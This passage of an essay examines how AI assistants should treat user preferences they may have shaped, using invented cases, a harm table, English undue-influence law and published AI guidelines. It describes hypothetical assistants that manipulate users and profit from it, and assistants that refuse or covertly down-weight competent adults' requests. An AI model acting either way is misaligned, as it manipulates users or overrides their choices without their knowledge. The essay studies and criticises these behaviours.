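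Even this trial would leave a problem for historical tests, because it couldn't show which people gave up their diets because of the assistant. Suppose 200 of 1,000 dieters who use an ordinary assistant give up, compared with 300 of another 1,000 who use a soothing one. If the soothing never helped anyone keep to a diet, it caused about 100 of the 300 to give up, and the other 200 would have done so anyway. Their conversations may help tell them apart, since someone who gave up before the soothing began is not one of the 100. But for many of the rest, we could say only that there is roughly a one in three chance that the assistant made the difference. That is enough for the developers to change how they train the assistant, but it leaves a good deal of doubt about whether any particular person's request for a burger is her own.

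## What a system should do with a preference that fails the test

An assistant that was certain Alice's wish for a burger wasn't her own would still have to decide what to do about her dinner. Suppose a stage hypnotist gives a man a lasting fear of dogs. On a historical account, the fear isn't his own, and he may well wish to be rid of it. A friend booking a table at a restaurant with a dog should still ask to sit away from it, because the man would be as miserable beside it as someone whose fear came from a bite.

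A system that ignores a preference also needs something else to act on. Alice's assistant could follow her earlier instruction about her diet. Beth left no such instruction before the dean's brainwashers changed her, so anyone who ignored her wish to work late would have to follow either the values she had last year or their own idea of what is good for her.

### Five responses

The assistant could disregard the preference. If the diagnosis is right, this keeps Alice from acting on a wish that the assistant gave her, but she still has the wish and now nobody will help her with it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the assistant has refused to help a competent adult because it misjudged her wish as not her own. People who would satisfy preferences as they stand fear this mistake most, and Alice would find it hard to prove that the assistant had made it.

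Giving the preference less weight is a workable compromise for some tasks. An assistant planning a month of meals could include burgers once a week instead of three times. But for a single order, a lower weight either has the same effect as a refusal or makes no difference. It is also easy to hide. Alice would notice a refusal, but she might never notice that her menus included more lentils, and then she couldn't correct the assistant if it had misjudged her preference.

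Delaying and asking again works best when the influence wears off. Someone who wants a timeshare at the end of a sales presentation may not want one a few days later. Delay does little about a lasting change, and an assistant that keeps soothing Alice overnight will get a firmer answer in the morning. If the system wrongly decides that a preference fails the test, the harm from waiting depends on the request. A day's delay inconveniences someone moving her savings but amounts to a refusal for someone ordering dinner. People also dislike being asked. Sturgeon and colleagues, whose benchmark rewards clarifying questions, accept that experienced users may prefer a useful answer straight away.

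Offering information or alternatives does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong, provided the assistant does it once. The assistant could show Alice the messages in which it soothed her, mention a place nearby that does good salads, and then order whatever she chooses. This is close to Khader's advice to deliberate with people. If the diagnosis is right, information and alternatives may not work, since the later Alice can read the whole record and not mind. The assistant also chooses what to show her, which gives it another chance to influence her.

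Finally, the assistant could comply without letting anyone gain from the influence. It orders the burger but stops soothing her. Its developers don't count her satisfaction as a success when they next train it, and the company takes no commission on the order. If the diagnosis is right, Alice still eats the burger, and her health may suffer. If the diagnosis is wrong, she loses nothing, and the company loses a little money and some genuine feedback.

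### A worked case with invented numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 people who once asked an assistant to help them keep to a diet now ask it for fast food. The assistant talked 100 of them out of their diets, and the other 900 changed their own minds. A test detects 80 of the 100, but it also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 900, which is 90 people. The chance that it is right about someone it flags is

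$$\frac{80}{80 + 90} \approx 0.47$$

We can compare the responses by assigning each mistake a harm score. Giving someone an explanation she didn't need scores 1. Refusing a meal to someone who has thought it over scores 10. Ordering as usual for someone the assistant manipulated also scores 10, which includes the harm of rewarding the assistant for the manipulation.

| Response to a flagged request | Cost if the test is right | Cost if it is wrong | Total for 170 people |
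|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refuse | 2 | 10 | 1,060 |
| Give it less weight, and order something lighter | 5 | 5 | 850 |
| Wait a day and ask again | 4 | 4 | 680 |
| Show her what happened, then do as she says | 4 | 1 | 410 |
| Order it, with no gain from the influence | 6 | 0 | 480 |
| Order as usual | 10 | 0 | 800 |

On these figures, refusing is worse than ignoring the test. Refusing would beat showing people what happened only if the test were right about more than 82 per cent of those it flagged. With the same detection rate, that would require a false-alarm rate of just under 2 per cent. Nobody has shown that a test of authenticity can be nearly that accurate.

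Another advantage of the rule against gaining from the influence is that it doesn't require a diagnosis of each person, so developers can apply it to all 1,000 people, including the 20 whom the test misses. The total loss is then 600, compared with 1,000 if the assistant orders as usual for everyone. Developers can also add an explanation for the people the test flags. If the rule and explanation together result in a loss of 3 when the test is right and 1 when it is wrong, the total for all 1,000 falls to 450.

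The ranking depends heavily on how much harm each option could do, and a request for a burger favours complying. If someone asks to sign over her house, a fortnight's delay would do little harm compared with losing the house, so waiting and sending her to an independent adviser would probably rank above complying.

### Capacity and undue influence

English law has separate rules for people who can't make a decision and people whom someone else has improperly influenced. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, covers the first group. It requires others to assume that a person can make a decision until it is established that she can't, and to take all practicable steps to help her make it. They may not conclude that she lacks capacity "merely because" her decision is unwise. She lacks it only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to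 understand, retain, use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate her decision. If she lacks capacity, someone else decides in her best interests, taking into account her past and present wishes.

In 2015 the Court of Protection applied these rules to a woman known as C, who refused dialysis after an overdose damaged her kidneys. She had a good chance of recovering but dreaded growing old and losing what she called her "sparkle". The hospital argued that she couldn't weigh the information properly. The judge disagreed and held that the decision was hers, while accepting that many people would be appalled by her reasons.

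The Act sets competence conditions, which Alice would easily meet in all three histories. The doctrine of undue influence is much closer to a test of authenticity, because a court applying it considers how someone came to make a gift. The classic case, *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), resembles Paul's. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave about £7,000 to the mother superior, Miss Skinner. The order's rules discouraged the sisters from seeking outside advice. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued six years later. The Court of Appeal thought she could have reclaimed whatever remained of the money when she left, but a majority held that she had waited too long. The judges didn't think Miss Skinner had been dishonest or had kept the money for herself, so a court can set aside a gift without finding that anyone meant to manipulate the giver.

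The judges didn't need to know what Miss Allcard was thinking either. The House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) that a court may presume undue influence if one person trusted another and then made a transaction that calls for explanation. The person who benefited then has to show that the giver acted freely, often by pointing to independent advice. A similar presumption would suit history (b). If Alice asked an assistant to protect her diet and it ends up ordering her burgers and getting high ratings for it, its developers should have to explain what happened, without Alice having to prove that she used to feel differently.

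Incapacity and undue influence have different consequences. If a court finds that a woman lacks capacity for a decision, someone else makes it for her. If it sets aside her gift for undue influence, the recipient returns the money and she can spend it as she likes or give it away again. The remedy removes the influencer's gain without lowering her standing. This matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lacking autonomy invites paternalism and possibly pity. An assistant that declares Alice's preference inauthentic and overrules it treats her more like someone who lacks capacity than like Miss Allcard.

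Courts can also protect people from influence when no money has changed hands. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), a council tried to protect an elderly couple from their son, who was allegedly bullying his father to transfer the house and pressing for his mother to go into a care home. The Court of Appeal confirmed that judges may intervene even if people like the parents have mental capacity, and the orders in the case restrained the son.

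The analogy is imperfect because a gift made under undue influence stands until the giver or her estate challenges it, so Paul gets no help while he remains content, whereas developers can change how they train an assistant without waiting for a complaint. Wills also fit this pattern less well, because a dead woman can't remake her will, and setting it aside may defeat what she wanted. Courts have required anyone challenging a will for undue influence to prove coercion, without the benefit of a presumption. In 2025 the Law Commission recommended letting courts infer undue influence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect it.

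### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

The two companies' guidelines for their models mostly follow the same pattern, restricting influence and leaving decisions with the user. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reported that Claude's constitution was published on 21 January 2026. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith apply users' right to run their own lives even to risky choices. The model may express concern about a dangerous but legal activity, but should accept "that this is the person's decision to make". They also warn the model against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

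They require that reliance be the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". This allows for someone who asks for code and doesn't want a lesson in writing it. If she has said she wants to improve her own skills, the model should take that into account. They don't offer this condition as a general test of which wishes count.

Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as an attempt to influence people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Like other definitions based on bypassing reason, this one fits history (b) badly. Their rule against deception fits better, because it covers false impressions created by selective emphasis or technically true statements. These honesty norms apply only to what Claude itself asserts, so if a user wants help manipulating someone else, Claude has to consider the possible harm instead.

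According to one passage, later instructions generally take precedence over earlier ones, but a user can set up a game that determines how the model should treat what she says later in the same conversation. Alice's first instruction, to refuse unhealthy food, has this form. But a game that lasts an afternoon is much easier to honour than a diet that lasts for months, and the passage doesn't settle what the model should do when it has helped to change the user's mind.

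OpenAI issued the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, replacing one from 18 August. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

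The new version also covers the use of old preferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. This is a good way to handle Alice's old instruction. The assistant could mention that she once asked it to refuse such orders and ask whether she still wants that. She could then correct the assumption, which she couldn't do if the assistant quietly gave her request less weight. Infobae also reports that a model may adopt a particular perspective if the user asks, but shouldn't assume she wants one just because it thinks she would like to hear it. A model that followed this rule would probably have soothed Alice less.

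OpenAI has made more direct promises about manipulation. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the same update discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 25 March, adds that the company doesn't intend to optimise responses for time users spend on the site without benefit.

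These documents describe the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The job-offer example seems open to this criticism, since nobody has tampered with the applicant's preference for predictable hours.

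### Is limiting the system's own influence enough?

A developer could use the conditions of authenticity only to restrain its own assistant, and otherwise let the assistant do what people ask. This approach has several advantages. The developer has records of what its assistant wrote and can run trials to see how it changes people, but it knows very little about a user's family or the advertising she has seen. It can also restrain the assistant before anyone's preferences have changed, so nobody has to tell an adult that her wish isn't really hers. And people who disagree about authenticity can agree on the restraint. Harsanyi, for example, might hold that the soothed Alice's informed preference is for the burger and still object to a company that profits from having changed her.

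English law takes a similar approach to banks. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded a Barclays customer, Mrs Philipp, to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the bank had no duty to question her instructions, because they were clear and she had given them herself. If a bank has no such duty when it transfers someone's life savings, it would be awkward to require more suspicion from an assistant that orders dinner.

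But limiting the assistant's own influence doesn't protect Paul from the retreat centre. Suppose he asks his assistant to set up a monthly payment to the centre. The assistant had no part in creating his desire to give, so under this policy it helps the centre collect the money. If assistants always do this, manipulating people becomes more profitable, because manipulators can rely on other systems to act on the desires they create.

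The policy also has a loophole, because a company could use one product to soothe Alice and another to take her orders, then claim that the ordering product had influenced nobody. Developers can close it fairly easily by applying the limit to everything the company runs and to partners who share its revenue. Courts have long done something similar in undue influence cases, by recovering a gift from an innocent person who got it from the influencer without paying for it.

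Paul's case is harder because the centre has no connection with the assistant's developer. It would be better for the law to deal with the centre, and for the assistant to be careful without reaching a verdict about Paul, than for the assistant to filter his preference by refusing to act on it or giving it less weight. To filter it, the assistant would need to know what happened at the centre, and if it got this wrong, it would be stopping Paul from supporting a cause he believes in.

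The *Etridge* case shows how this might work. It concerned wives who had guaranteed their husbands' business debts, often with the family home. The House of Lords held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers such a guarantee. The bank should make sure a solicitor explains the risks to her in person, without her husband in the room, but it doesn't have to find out whether he pressured her. If she still wants to sign, the bank can normally rely on her signature. Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

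An assistant could follow the same pattern. A large gift to an organisation that has a hold over the giver is a reason for caution, whatever his motives. The assistant could suggest that Paul speak to somebody independent, propose a payment he can cancel, and wait a week before setting it up. If Paul still wants to give after taking advice, the assistant should set up the payments. This may help the centre profit from what it did, and Paul may one day want the money back, but he can still stop giving. In Alice's case, if a restaurant chain's chatbot soothed her, the assistant could remind her once of her old instruction and then order the meal, since one burger is too minor to call for independent advice.
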